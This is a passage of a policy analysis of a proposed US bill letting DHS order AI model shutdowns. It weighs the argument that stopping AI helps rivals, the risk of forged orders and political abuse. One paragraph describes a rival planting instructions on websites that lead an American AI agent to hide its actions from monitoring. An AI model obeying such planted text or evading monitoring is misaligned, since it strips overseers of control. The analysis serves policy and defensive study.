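An American company can technically cut off a foreign army that uses its model over the internet as easily as any other customer, but the bill allows a shutdown order only after certain incidents. Using the model to plan a war is not a listed incident if the model performs as expected. A government that objected to the war would need another power, such as export controls. If there were a listed incident, the company would have to notify users of the order where practicable, which could warn the army to save its work and switch to another model.

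The bill covers technology that a company offers through a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so it probably does not cover open-weight models that people download. DHS may consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it could try to extend the law to open-weight developers. DHS could then order American companies to stop hosting a model, but copies in other countries would keep running.

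Legislation would have the least effect on the rival state's cyber agent. The rival does not sell the agent, so the rival would not be a covered company, and it would ignore an order from Washington anyway. The bill also allows DHS to investigate abroad only in line with applicable law.

California's plan and the Frontier Act would handle unreleased models better than H.R. 9917 would. Neither would make the last two cases much easier, because a legislature can't give its officials control over computers in another country.

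### The argument from rivals who continue

President Trump wants American AI companies to keep advancing so that they stay ahead of China, as The Korea Times reports. Opponents of domestic kill switches can turn this into a general argument:

1. A country's security depends on how its AI compares with its rivals' AI.
2. Stopping its own AI does nothing to stop theirs.
3. Therefore a country that stops its own AI becomes weaker and gains nothing.

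The premises are often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the system is malfunctioning. An American agent attacking American hospitals does not protect the United States from China. Stopping it removes a harm, whatever Chinese systems are doing.

Officials may not know whether the system is malfunctioning. Let v be the daily value of a sound system, including any advantage over rivals, and let h be the daily harm from a faulty one. If m is the chance that the system is faulty, stopping it is worthwhile when

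m × h > (1 − m) × v, or m > v ÷ (v + h).

With illustrative values of 1 for v and 9 for h, officials should stop the system if they think there is more than a 10% chance that it is faulty. If competition with a rival triples v, the threshold rises to 25%. Competition therefore increases the loss from a false alarm and gives a government reason to ask for better evidence before acting. But as long as a faulty system does any harm, the threshold stays below 100%, so officials should still stop the system if they are sure enough that it is faulty.

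How much a country loses by stopping its AI also depends on how long the stop lasts. If its AI development is six months ahead of a rival's and the rival continues at the same speed, a two-week pause uses up about 8% of the lead, and a one-year pause leaves the country six months behind. Much shorter stops can matter for AI already in use. If software that defends a network goes offline for an hour during an attack, the attackers may have enough time to succeed.

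| | Stop lasting days | Lasting stop |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning system | Usually worth it, especially with a backup ready | Worth it only if nobody can repair or replace the system |
| Working capability | Small loss in peacetime, possibly a serious one in a war | Largest loss to rivals |

The argument is strongest against permanently giving up a capability that works. Even then, "gains nothing" can be an exaggeration. In another invented example, two states each run an AI project with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm both. The combined risk is

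1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

If one state stops, the risk falls to 5%, about half of what it was, but that state loses the race. It would be much better off if both stopped, which is why people who want a long slowdown usually also want international agreement.

Public debate tends to conflate a slowdown with a kill switch. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Trump dismissed the fears behind such calls as a hoax. Trump's argument about China applies to Amodei's proposal, because a country that slows development could lose its lead. It is a weaker objection to H.R. 9917, which would not stop anything until after an incident.

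Under California's plan, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a cap could last for years, so its supporters have to answer the argument about rivals directly. They could say the practice is too dangerous for anyone, but then they would also need a way to get China to limit it.

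Some supporters of kill switches argue that a reliable switch helps a country compete. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies that can shut down their agents to release products sooner and win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which might refuse to buy a system that nobody can stop. But Beall gives no figures, and customers might avoid a product that the government could turn off.

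### Attack and political abuse

If an enemy could trigger a country's shutdown mechanism, the country might lose its AI-based cyber defences shortly before an attack. H.R. 9917 limits this danger because each company would keep its own controls, with no central shutdown control, so an attacker would have to break into them one by one. Companies that run models on their own servers can already turn them off, so the bill would give an attacker little more to exploit at those companies.

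The orders would create a new weakness, because somebody could forge one. A company that received a convincing forgery, and faced fines of $20 million a day, might shut down before checking that the order was real. DHS could reduce the risk by signing its orders cryptographically and having companies confirm them by telephone.

A rival could also provoke a genuine order by planting instructions on websites that cause an American agent to hide its actions from monitoring. The bill would count this as an incident even if nobody was harmed. The requirement that orders be proportionate would let DHS block the websites or disable one ability instead of stopping the whole model. A tested backup would help more, since the rival would then gain little by provoking a shutdown.

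Political abuse is harder to prevent by technical means. The homeland security secretary would decide whether an incident had happened and rule on the company's first appeal. A president who disliked a company could press the secretary to find an incident. This danger is plausible, since federal courts have already disagreed about whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its criticism. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who may use kill switches and when. H.R. 9917 names the decision-maker, but its broad definition of lost control gives the secretary wide discretion.

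Supporters can reply that the government already has powers with fewer limits. The June order required no incident. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and a court could review the decision. These limits would make abuse easier to expose. But the bill would not repeal the export rules, so an administration that couldn't meet the new conditions could use those rules instead.

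The same discretion would let an administration choose not to act. The homeland security secretary serves the president, and a president determined to beat China might not want a leading American model stopped, even after a serious incident. California's plan would give the decision to a second government, which might act when Washington would not. Companies would then face two governments that could abuse the power.

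Congress could reduce the risk of abuse without slowing emergency stops. It could let DHS stop a model immediately but have the order expire after, say, 14 days unless a court extended it. A government with good evidence would lose little, and a company that had angered the president would not have to keep its model offline until it won an appeal.
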